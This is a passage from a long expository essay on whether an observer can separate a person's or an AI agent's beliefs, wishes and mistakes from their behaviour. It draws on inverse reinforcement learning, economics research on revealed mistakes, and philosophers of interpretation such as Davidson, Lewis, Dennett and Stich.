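r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where β is the discount factor and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability, as she sees it, that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose β is 0.9, h is 5 at the corner and h is 0 elsewhere. Setting out for the corner now earns her an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and anything she does at the corner costs an extra 5. Seen from home, that later cost also comes to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel. At the corner both actions cost the same extra 5, so her choice there doesn't change either. The observer cannot tell whether she enjoys setting out for the corner and dislikes leaving it.

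*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes the converse, that every reward function producing the same policy is a shaped version of the true one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that this remains true however rich the data are. One of these reward functions gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. It fits her behaviour perfectly and closely resembles the greedy pair, since it amounts to claiming that she wants to do what she does.

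The shaped rewards and the original rewards predict different behaviour once the world changes. If roadworks force everyone who sets out for the corner to go to the crossroads instead, a woman with the shaped rewards still gets 4.5 for setting out but no longer loses 5 at the corner. She will therefore set out more often than a woman with the original rewards.

Extra assumptions can make the answer unique. If her beliefs and discount factor are known, assuming the reward for one action in each state is enough, because that leaves three unknown rewards and three numbers from which to work them out. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the others will be wrong too, even though the model still fits her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in two environments that work differently enough can also determine her rewards, up to a constant.

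To determine people's beliefs, economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that those beliefs match the actual probabilities. This removes 12 of the 19 unknowns but rules out false beliefs, as did the earlier assumption that the woman knew the shop was closed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that learned rewards can also include the effects of beliefs when the model leaves out part of a person's situation. Researchers can also start from known rewards and infer beliefs, as they have done with professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win.

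### Rain, or the value of money in the rain

Beliefs and values are hard to separate even in a single choice between two gambles. Suppose a friend offers the woman a choice of two tickets. The first pays a prize if it rains tomorrow, the second pays the same prize if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which she gets. Here are two people she might be.

| | Chance of rain | Value of the prize in rain | Product | Chance of dry | Value of the prize if dry | Product |
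|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 0.75 | 6.67 | 5 |

The second woman thinks rain is unlikely, but money is worth three times as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi. If everything that can happen in the rain is worth twice as much to her as to the first woman, and everything that can happen on a dry day two-thirds as much, the two will agree about every ticket and every plan. This works for any chance of rain above zero and below one. If we replace each state's probability P with another probability Q and multiply every value in that state by P/Q, the products of probability and value do not change. In the standard models, only these products affect decisions, as Drèze (2018) notes in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*. Economists call this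 the problem of *state-dependent utility*.

If the true chance of rain is 25 per cent, only the first woman has a false belief, but nothing they choose will show which of them is mistaken. New information doesn't help. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one. The first now thinks rain is 67 per cent likely and the second 40 per cent. The first values the rain ticket at 6.67 and the dry ticket at 3.33, and the second values them at 8 and 4. Both value the rain ticket exactly twice as much as the dry one.

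This is a problem even for the optimistic view that an observer needs only probabilities, not a unique answer. Both women are equally likely to make any given choice, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the first woman three times as likely as the second will still think so after watching her for a lifetime. The usual solution is to infer her beliefs from bets for money, assuming that money is worth the same to her in any weather.

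### How much of a world model shows in behaviour

An observer who can't identify a belief exactly may still be able to narrow it to a range. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out how narrow that range can get for AI systems that act on an internal model of causes and effects. They assume that the observer can see what the system is trying to maximise and that the system always picks the option it thinks best. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the results of its decisions are true in the settings where the observer has watched it.

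Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models match everything the AI has seen and done so far. In the first, treatment 1 will help 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 will help 20 per cent. In the second, treatment 1 will help 40 per cent and treatment 0 will help 80 per cent. If the first model is true but the AI believes the second, this false belief will lead it to choose the wrong treatment, and an observer could not detect the false belief from the AI's record so far.

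The record narrows the range of what the AI might believe about how much better treatment 1 is than treatment 0 for the new patients, measured as the difference between their success rates. Without any data, the AI's estimate of this difference could be anything from −1 to 1, and the record narrows it to between −0.4 and 0.8. The AI could therefore still think either treatment is better. If its beliefs about the familiar patients may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. The range also widens if the AI's goal only resembles the one the observer thinks it has, and if there is no known link between the two goals, the record is useless.

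Other beliefs don't show in behaviour at all. By one measure, an AI's decisions are fair if a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour is always compatible with its believing that its decisions are fair in this sense. Their bounds help predict an agent that is right about familiar things, but they help much less with finding false beliefs, because the observer has to assume that most of the agent's beliefs are true.

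### Which objections weaken the argument

Theorem 1 is easy to prove because a planner can be any function, however silly. Nobody believes that the woman would walk to the grocer's whatever she wanted, but excluding that indifferent planner means assuming that people's actions depend on their wishes, an assumption that doesn't come from her behaviour. Similarly, Baker and colleagues assumed that students plan well and dislike needless walking, which let them infer that the student who walked past the Korean food truck had a false belief. The theorem doesn't contradict their result, but it does mean that the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. The objection that some planners are silly also doesn't apply to the 19 unknowns or the rain tickets, where everyone is rational.

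The argument about simplicity is weaker. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions really are short. In a published review of an earlier draft, a NeurIPS (2018) reviewer objected that the constants in the argument could be large, though they expected the central claim to hold. Their size matters because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit. An explanation 20 bits longer is then about a million times less likely, so the degenerate pairs could be almost as simple as the best explanation and still be very improbable.

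It is also possible that the sensible pair is the shortest explanation of all. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think it is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it may be to write down something like beliefs and wishes. A "law" that lists every event would explain the whole history of the universe, yet physicists have still found short laws. However, physicists can test their laws by prediction, while the sensible pair and its reversal predict exactly the same behaviour. Even if simplicity favoured something like the sensible pair, it would do little to determine which way round the wishes go.

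The problem remains even when observers know more than the woman's policy, such as what she has read and what she says she thinks. The observer in the theorem already knows the environment, including the notice about the new opening hours, but doesn't know how she gets from reading a notice to believing it, because that step belongs to the planner. Her answers to questions are also behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) extends the point to everything people have ever written. One very simple explanation of all that text is that people are always rational and use words only to get what they want, as a dishonest politician does in speeches.

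Even when people do nothing but compare options, their choices can be ambiguous in this way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats such a choice as the result of a real preference, the attention the person pays to it, and a default that they fall back on. In a simple version,

log-odds of choosing A over B = attention × (value of A − value of B) + default towards A

Someone who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time has log-odds of about 1 for choosing A. With attention set at 1, the person may value A at 1 more than B and have no default, or value B at 1 more than A and have a default of 2 towards A. Both combinations give the same log-odds, so observing more choices of the same kind cannot show which is right.

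Looking inside a person might distinguish between minds that behave identically. In the poker example, one version of Alice runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and the other runs one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Anyone who could read the program and knew what its variables stood for could tell which Alice they were dealing with. A brain's variables aren't labelled, so that knowledge would have to come from somewhere else. This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about behaviour, but it does point to another source of evidence.

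Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would need some too. One example would be the philosophers' principle of charity, that people's beliefs are mostly true. Armstrong later described an optimistic case, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a program to learn the difference and then interpret everything people have written about the subject. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too closely connected for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong's example is again anchoring, which is formally very close to a taste. If someone will pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number,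 a program could record a bias, or it could record that this person likes chocolate more after seeing high numbers.

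## How small assumptions can expose a mistaken belief

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They usually infer what people want from what they choose, which goes wrong if people choose by mistake. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) accept that behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from mistakes, but argue that adding very small assumptions is sometimes enough. For example, if a dollar is worth the same to someone whether a coin lands heads or tails, an observer can infer from their bets what they believe about the coin, and compare that belief with the coin's actual odds.

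### Rational people need assumptions too

An economist who sees a woman choose blueberries over huckleberries normally concludes that she likes blueberries more, and that anyone choosing for her should pick blueberries. Some economists refuse to allow for mistaken choices, because a theory of mistakes needs assumptions that they cannot test against behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the ordinary method needs such assumptions too, even if everyone is perfectly rational.

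The paper's example is a woman who chooses cake over a painful death whenever she can. Suppose that how much she likes an outcome depends on what else she could have had. The numbers here are invented.

| What she can have | What she gets | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Only death | Death | 10 |
| Only cake | Cake | 5 |
| Cake or death | Cake | 3 |
| Cake or death | Death | 0 |

A rational person could always choose cake over death and still be best off if someone imposed death on her. Asking which she would like imposed doesn't help, because that gives her the choice again, and she picks cake. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) prove more generally that, whatever choices an economist observes, any situation could be the one that makes the person happiest.

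Someone who always shares money when they can may enjoy sharing, or may share out of guilt and wish the chance had never come up. Their choices are the same either way. Economists resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the options people turn down do not affect how much they enjoy the one they take. That assumption is often reasonable, but no choice can confirm it.

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this one relies on a strange mind that fits the behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists already choose their assumptions by plausibility and could choose assumptions about mistakes the same way. They don't conclude that economists should stop judging what is good for people.

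### A price that reveals a belief

In their method, the researcher assumes just enough about people's preferences to infer beliefs from bets, then compares those beliefs with the objective odds. If the two differ, the researcher looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains what people do in other settings.

The bets work as follows. Let E be some event, such as a coin landing tails. The researcher tells the woman that a computer will draw a price r at random between 0 and 1, and asks for the highest price at which she would still bet on E. If r comes out below the price she names, she bets on E and wins $1 with probability 1 − r if E happens. Otherwise she bets against E and wins $1 with probability r if E does not happen. If P(E) is the probability she gives to E, she sees her chances of winning as:

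betting on E: (1 − r) × P(E)

betting against E: r × (1 − P(E))

Betting on E is better when the first is larger than the second. Multiplying out gives

P(E) − r × P(E) > r − r × P(E)

and since r × P(E) appears on both sides, this comes down to P(E) > r. She should therefore bet on E at every price below P(E) and against it at every price above, so the price at which she switches is the probability she gives to E.

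She has no reason to name a different price, because her answer doesn't affect the price the computer draws. Suppose she thinks tails has a probability of 0.55 but says 0.40, and r is 0.50. She then gets the bet on heads, which she thinks has a 22.5 per cent chance of winning, instead of the bet on tails, which she thinks has a 27.5 per cent chance.

The procedure assumes that she prefers a higher chance of a dollar to a lower one, and that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not E happens. Her attitude to risk does not matter, because she can only win a dollar or nothing. The second assumption failed for the two women with the rain tickets, but it is hard to doubt when E concerns a coin.

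Ordinary choices can also serve as bets. When the woman walked to the closed grocer's, she was betting that it was open, but to work out the odds she had in mind, an observer must know how much she values groceries from each shop. With the betting procedure, the observer has to assume only that a dollar keeps its value.

### Six heads in a row

Suppose the coin is fair and E is tails on the next flip. In Kőszegi and Rabin's invented example, the woman's price depends on the flips she has just seen. The last column, calculated from her prices, shows what an observer would have to believe about her tastes to maintain that she knows the odds.

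| Flips she has seen | Price at which she switches | Actual chance of tails | If she knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | A dollar is worth the same either way |
| Six heads | 0.55 | 0.50 | A dollar is worth 22% more after tails |
| Six tails | 0.45 | 0.50 | A dollar is worth 22% more after heads |

The simpler explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". This belief slightly lowers her chance of winning. If she has seen six heads and the price is 0.52, she bets on tails and wins 24 per cent of the time, when a bet on heads would have won 26 per cent of the time.

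The last column is possible, though Kőszegi and Rabin call it "wacky". They concede elsewhere that a rational theory can always be made to copy a theory of mistakes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they prefer to explain her bets by a false belief because that predicts what she will do in new settings, whereas explaining them by odd tastes requires another odd taste for each setting. So the bets do not refute the impossibility theorem, but they show how strange her tastes would have to be for her beliefs to be true.

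Knowing the false belief also helps an observer find out what she likes. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. After six tails she prefers the reverse, and with no flips seen she doesn't mind. An observer who thinks she knows the odds cannot explain this, because both arrangements give her an even chance of each fruit. But if she believes that tails has a probability of 0.55, her choice after six heads means that

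0.55 × blueberries + 0.45 × huckleberries > 0.45 × blueberries + 0.55 × huckleberries

which is true only if blueberries are worth more to her.

The same reasoning can explain choices that look perverse. In the 2007 paper, someone who has just seen three heads chooses between two bets. The first gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and the second gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The person takes the second, which gives one less piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands. Someone who believes in the gambler's fallacy might do this to have the oranges on tails, which they think is "due". If they put tails at 60 per cent, and each extra piece of fruit is worth as much to them as the last, they must value an orange at more than three and a half apples.

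The theory of the mistake also has to work outside the laboratory. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, show that several known errors about randomness could come from a single false belief, that the share of heads so far will drift back towards the coin's true share on the very next flips. This is like treating each flip as a draw from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each draw, the ball is put back and one of the opposite kind is added. After six heads, seven of the eight balls are marked "tails". Real believers are presumably less extreme, but the urn's prediction depends on more than the latest run. After four heads, a tail and another head, six of the eight balls are still marked "tails", although the latest run is only one flip long.

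People with this belief should also expect too much alternation, and they do. A special taste for dollars after tails would not explain this. They think HHTHTH is likelier than HHHHTT, though with a fair coin each has a 1 in 64 chance. Noor and Payró cite a casino study in which over 65 per cent of roulette players bet against a colour that had just come up five times in a row. They also report that Spotify made its shuffle less random in 2014 because users complained when it played songs by one artist in succession.

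### Bets on one's own future

People can also be wrong about their own future choices. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman will later choose between candy and an apple, and can attach one cent to either now. She gets the cent only if she picks that option. If she puts it on the apple and then eats the candy, she has probably wrongly predicted her own choice. This inference assumes that one cent is too little to change what she eats, and that she would rather get the cent than not.

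Bets of this kind could show that people expect their present mood to last, a mistake economists call *projection bias*. For example, people who are hungry today might bet that they will order a full meal on some later date, and people who have just eaten might bet on an appetiser, even though what they order will depend only on how hungry they are then. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin users put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Users who were craving at the time offered more than users who were not, although their present state had nothing to do with how they would feel when the dose came.

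The procedure fails when people are unsure what they will do. Someone who chooses television over exercise three times out of four may still bet on exercising, to give themselves a reason to do it. This bet loses money on average, but it need not reflect a false belief. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

A bet can also reveal that someone is mistaken without revealing why. In one example, a pregnant woman wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have known what she wanted but been unable to hold out, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Her prediction was wrong either way, but a helper who picks the wrong explanation will do the opposite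 of what she needs.

### Whether economists should look for mistakes at all

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, first circulated in about 2005) that economic models exist only to explain choices. On this view, economists can test two models by observing choices if the models predict different ones, but otherwise have no reason to care which model is true. Gul and Pesendorfer do accept psychology as a source of ideas for models, in a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes.

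One reply is that economists already make claims about minds. Econlib (2006) points out that economists build subjective probabilities into their models and psychologists test those assumptions in experiments, so a failed test counts against the models. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics also has content that no choice procedure could reveal, as in the cake example.

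Gul and Pesendorfer's position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict bets, but it is no use to someone who wants to help the woman with the coin. She may believe that tails is due after heads, or she may simply enjoy betting on tails after heads, and the two explanations can predict exactly the same bets. A friend should tell her that earlier flips don't affect the next one if she holds the mistaken belief, but should leave her alone if she just enjoys the bet.

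The opposite danger is to call an unusual preference a mistake. Some models in behavioural economics assume that people get things wrong, while others assume only that they want something unexpected, and writers on law and policy sometimes confuse the two. For example, many people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. They may do this to avoid regret, in which case they need not be wrong about anything, but some legal writers have called it irrational and suggested rules to correct it. The betting method gives some protection against this error because it finds a mistake only where there is a belief to compare with the facts.

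Recent experiments suggest that this caution is wise. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner with the person's information and aims, but a perfect ability to calculate, would have chosen differently. They tested three ways of detecting such choices. In the main experiment, 999 participants made choices such as between $14 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $30. Other tasks looked similar but involved no risk, such as a choice between $14 and "0.5 × $30", both certain. Because the second option was worth $15, anyone who took the $14 had made an error.

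When one option was certain, people took it 76 per cent of the time, though someone who cared only about the average payment would have taken it half the time. The three tests disagreed about whether this caution was a mistake:

- **Matching errors.** People also favoured the plain amount in the riskless tasks, taking it 64 per cent of the time when it was right only half the time. By this test, the caution looks like a mistake.
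- **Confidence.** People who felt unsure of their choice took the safe option 43 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the rest. By this test, the lack of caution looks like the mistake.
- **Understanding.** In a version where people first filled in a table of the odds and payments, those who got it right took the safe option 75 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for those who got it wrong. By this test, the caution does not come from misunderstanding.

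Follow-up experiments gave reasons to distrust the first two tests. People often said they were unsure only because a gamble might turn out badly, and some thought the riskless tasks were risky. When people recognised that there was no risk, the match between the two kinds of task largely disappeared. Checking what people understand is also closest to Kőszegi and Rabin's approach, because it compares people's beliefs with the facts. But this test can miss mistakes about things the researcher didn't ask about, and it missed about a quarter of the errors even in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was a matter of arithmetic.

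### When nobody knows the odds

The coin is a convenient example because people know its odds and their wealth doesn't otherwise depend on how it lands. An investor who already owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, so a dollar may then be worth more to them. Suppose they think the probability of a fall is 20 per cent, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after one. They will switch bets at a price of 0.33, and an observer who treats that price as the probability they believe in will think them far too pessimistic. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this problem. It affects one of their own applications, which is to find out whether small investors trade too often because they enjoy it or because they overrate the shares they buy.

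Even someone with nothing at stake may be betting on an event with no known odds. *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* (Noor and Payró, 2026) argues that the odds are unknown in most economic settings, and shows how an observer can still describe the person's belief. Suppose a trader sees a share go up twice and then down, and bets that it will go up next. Another rise would make the share of rises 3/4, and a fall would make it 1/2. If the trader expects the record to move towards some long-run share, that share must be above the midpoint, 5/8. If the trader then bets on a fall after four rises and two falls, the share of rises would become 5/7 with a rise or 4/7 with a fall, so the long-run share must be below their midpoint, 9/14. Together, the two bets place the long-run share between 0.625 and 0.643.

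This precisely describes a belief that may be true. Noor and Payró say that the trader may know something the analyst does not, and they decline to call the belief an error. They also mention a result that weakens even the coin example: people who seem to misunderstand a random process may mistrust what the experimenter told them about it. A woman who suspects that somebody arranged the flips to look balanced has good reason to bet on tails after six heads. If nobody arranged them, her suspicion is false, but it is about the experimenter, so a lesson in probability won't correct it.

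### How far the method reaches

Outside casinos and lotteries, few events have odds that everyone accepts. For some everyday events, an observer can check a person's confidence by counting how often the event happens. If, on each of a hundred days, the woman gives a probability of 0.9 that the grocer's is open, and it is open on sixty of them, she is overconfident. An observer who sees the shop shut on a single afternoon can tell that her belief is false, but not whether it was unreasonable. For her belief about whether her marriage will last, there are only statistics about other couples, and she may have good reasons to think they do not apply to her.

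It is harder still to see how a bet could reveal a mistaken principle. If the woman follows her rule of always buying from the family shop, she can bet correctly that it is closed and still walk there. A bet might expose a false belief behind the rule, such as that the owner is still poor, but she already knows that he is rich. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove a person's aims wrong if that person understands all the consequences and chooses well by their own standards. When people say that others care too little about their health to give up sugary drinks, they usually think the drinkers have missed some fact about the risks.

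However, an experiment can test people's choices against principles they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people, with money at stake, which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. When their choices between lotteries then broke those rules, many changed their choices. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) repeated the work and found no evidence that people saw violations of four of the rules as mistakes, perhaps because people have difficulty recognising the harder rules in a choice. In both studies the principle is the standard, so a conflict between them counts against the choice.

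The woman could also bet a dollar that she would still follow her rule after a week of thinking about its purpose. If she then gave up the rule, losing the bet would show that she had been wrong about her own future, but not whether she had been wrong to follow the rule or was wrong to abandon it.

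## Why attributing error presupposes shared truth

A bet reveals what someone believes only if they understand the bet. If the woman with the coin used "tails" for the side everyone else calls heads, her price of 0.55 would express a belief about heads, and an observer who didn't know this would report the wrong mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin can ignore that possibility because they and the people they study share a language and agree about coins and dollars. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can find a mistake without extensive agreement of this kind. On their view, an interpreter ascribes a belief only as part of an interpretation that also covers the person's words, wishes and actions.

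### Two unknowns in one sentence

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) describes two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast and so have a false belief about the boat. Or he may have seen the boat correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and nothing is in the way, Davidson thinks the second explanation is more likely.

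What the friend says depends on what he believes and on what his words mean. A listener who knows either can work out the other. Davidson's *radical interpretation* is the extreme case, in which the interpreter starts with neither because the speaker's language is completely unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how the interpreter could proceed. Suppose the interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker holds true, but not what they mean. If the speaker keeps making the same sounds when a rabbit is around, the interpreter guesses that the sounds are about rabbits. Many such guesses produce a rough dictionary, which the interpreter tests against further speech and uses to find where the speaker's beliefs differ from their own. The interpreter then revises the dictionary in light of those differences, and repeats the process until both the dictionary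 and the beliefs attributed to the speaker stop changing.

The guess about rabbits relies on the principle of charity, because it assumes that the speaker has noticed the rabbit and is right that it is there. Without that assumption, the sounds might equally mean "there's a stone", spoken by someone who mistakes every rabbit for a stone. Davidson therefore says that charity is "not an option", meaning that interpreters can't do without it, and that until they have matched the speaker's sentences with their own "there are no mistakes to make". Evidence can overturn any single ascription of belief, but not the principle, because without the principle there would be no ascriptions to test.

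The same reasoning applies to the closed shop. The woman can believe falsely that the family grocer's is open only if she has that shop in mind, which she does because she knows where it is, what it sells and that shops have opening hours. If she also thought it was in another country and sold only boats, an observer would have little reason to say her belief was about the grocer's. It is unclear how much she has to get right, because Davidson asks for agreement on most matters but gives no way of counting beliefs.

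Charity may matter less once interpreters can translate the language. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats it as a rule for making a provisional first translation. On that reading, an anthropologist who has learned the language can report that its speakers reason badly without breaking any rule of interpretation.

### Whether interpreters could all be wrong

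Davidson drew a much bigger conclusion, that most of anyone's beliefs about the world are true. *Davidson's Epistemology* (Sosa, 2003) discusses an objection by the philosopher Barry Stroud. Stroud points out that even if no interpreter could understand a speaker and still find most of the speaker's beliefs false, it doesn't follow that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Interpreters have only their own opinions about what caused the speaker's words, and those opinions may be wrong.

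Two people could stand in a street built for a film, where every shopfront is a painted board. Each could take the other to be talking about shops and find the other reliable, though both are wrong about every building. Davidson once tried to close this gap between agreement and truth by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. This interpreter would still have to use charity, so it would find people mostly right, and because it knows everything, it could not be mistaken about that. Davidson later regretted the device and wrote that if the case could be made with it, the case could be made better without it.

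His remaining argument is that our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. If the two people had spent their whole lives on the film set, painted boards would have caused their every use of the word "shop". The word would then mean something like "painted shopfront", and "there's a shop on the corner" would be true. If they had arrived only this morning, they would be wrong about the street but still right about most other things. Sosa agrees with Stroud that the stronger claim needs an extra argument of this sort, but isn't convinced the claim is false.

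Someone looking for mistakes doesn't need the stronger claim. But the weaker one implies that an interpreter who finds another person mostly right has learned little about whether either of them is right, since interpreting charitably would have produced that finding anyway.

### Six constraints on Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts from more evidence and uses more constraints. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything Karl has seen and every movement he has made. Lewis asks what else would determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, and proposes six constraints.

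| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true, and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
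| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether he or the interpreter puts them into words |

Lewis thinks that Davidson's method depends too heavily on speech. He prefers to infer Karl's beliefs and desires first, from Karl's experiences and behavior, and only then work out what his words mean. This is close to inverse planning, especially since Lewis would like to spell out Rationalization as choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

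These constraints exclude the degenerate pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A woman who always does what she hates most breaks Rationalization. A woman who wants nothing, or who wants only to take exactly the steps she takes, breaks Charity, because those are not desires that anyone ought to have. The constraints are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so they don't contradict the theorem. Lewis takes them from common sense, and holds that something counts as a set of beliefs and desires only if it more or less satisfies them. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a bolder idea in Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the best judgement of what someone believes can't differ from what they do believe. If either view is right, the degenerate pairs don't describe desires at all, so they are not rival accounts of what the woman wants.

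That answer doesn't work for the rain tickets. If the chance of rain is 25 per cent on the evidence, one interpretation gives the woman ordinary desires and a false belief about the rain, and the other gives her a true belief and an unusual desire for money in wet weather. Charity counts against both, but doesn't determine by how much. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation fits every constraint perfectly, different compromises may give different answers. But he does not accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this view his "credo" and gives no argument for it.

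### Charity and humanity at the closed shop

Under the crude form of charity, an interpreter should assume that Karl shares their beliefs wherever possible. Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for what Karl has been through, and to ascribe to him the errors the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. Richard Grandy had proposed a similar rule in 1973 and called it the *principle of humanity*.

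In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul doesn't know this philosopher exists, and anyone standing where Paul is would have made the mistake about the glass. Even so, an interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to be talking about the man in the garden.

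The two principles can also disagree about the woman. Suppose the grocer's changed its hours last week and she hasn't heard. The observer knows it is closed. Under crude charity, the observer assumes she knows this too, and concludes that she probably wanted the walk and has made no mistake. Under humanity, the observer assumes she believes what the observer would have believed without hearing of the change, that the shop is open, and concludes that she has a false belief.

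Suppose she read yesterday that the shop would be closed all week, but the owner changed his mind this morning and opened it. She walks there and buys groceries. Under crude charity, we would conclude that she knew it was open. Under the principle of humanity, she had good reason to think it was closed, so we need another explanation for her walk. She may have forgotten the notice, or she may have been following her rule.

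The principle of humanity leads to the more believable verdict in both cases, but it requires more information, because the observer has to know what she has seen and heard. It is also vague about how much of their own character the observer should keep when imagining being in her place. A cautious observer would have phoned the shop before leaving home, and might conclude that she must have known. For this reason, Lewis requires only an approximate match between Karl and the interpreter. People's training affects how they reason and what they like, so Karl may generalise more readily than the interpreter, or be fonder of raw eel.

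### The boy at the lemonade stand

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turns charity into a method of prediction called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats a person as rational, works out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and predicts that they will act accordingly. As a rule, the observer assumes that people believe all the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. This rule produces no false beliefs, so each one has to be explained by its own history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who mistakenly believes there is a snake on a barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. The woman's false belief could likewise come from her correct memory that the grocer's was open last Wednesday and her true belief that shops seldom change their hours.

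Mistakes in reasoning are harder to account for. Dennett starts by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and scales this back as needed. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that a perfectly rational believer cannot fail to put two facts together, so the theory cannot describe people who do. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. In another example, an astronaut can see an asteroid through the window and knows its gravity is pulling on the spacecraft, but forgets to allow for it when setting the controls. The woman who walks to the shop, knowing that it is Wednesday and that the shop shuts early on Wednesdays, makes the same kind of mistake. An observer who strictly assumed that she was perfectly rational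 would have to give her a false belief or a wish for a walk.

The obvious repair is to start from the ideal and add particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Zhi-Xuan's program does something like this when it limits how far ahead a player can plan. Dennett has at times seemed to accept such a repair, but he has also compared it to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has at most *k* illegal moves. A theory of what people ought to believe has no obvious place for such a number.

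Stich would drop the ideal of a perfect reasoner and say that people measure others against themselves. In his example, a safety engineer called Oscar failed to stop a dangerous operation because he didn't see what his data implied. Nobody could have seen it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Another employee, Otto, had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He saw it flash but says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. A perfect reasoner would have made neither mistake. Most people would excuse Oscar and suspect that Otto is hiding something, because they can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

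Stich also rejects an evolutionary argument, which he finds hinted at in Dennett's work, that natural selection would have removed creatures whose beliefs were mostly false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may still do better than an animal that checks whether those foods are safe.

### Beliefs that do not fit in one number

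On all these views, a belief is something a person has or lacks, or has to some degree. Programs usually store the degree as a probability, so "she gives the shop a 90 per cent chance of being open" fully describes her belief about it. Some beliefs don't fit this description.

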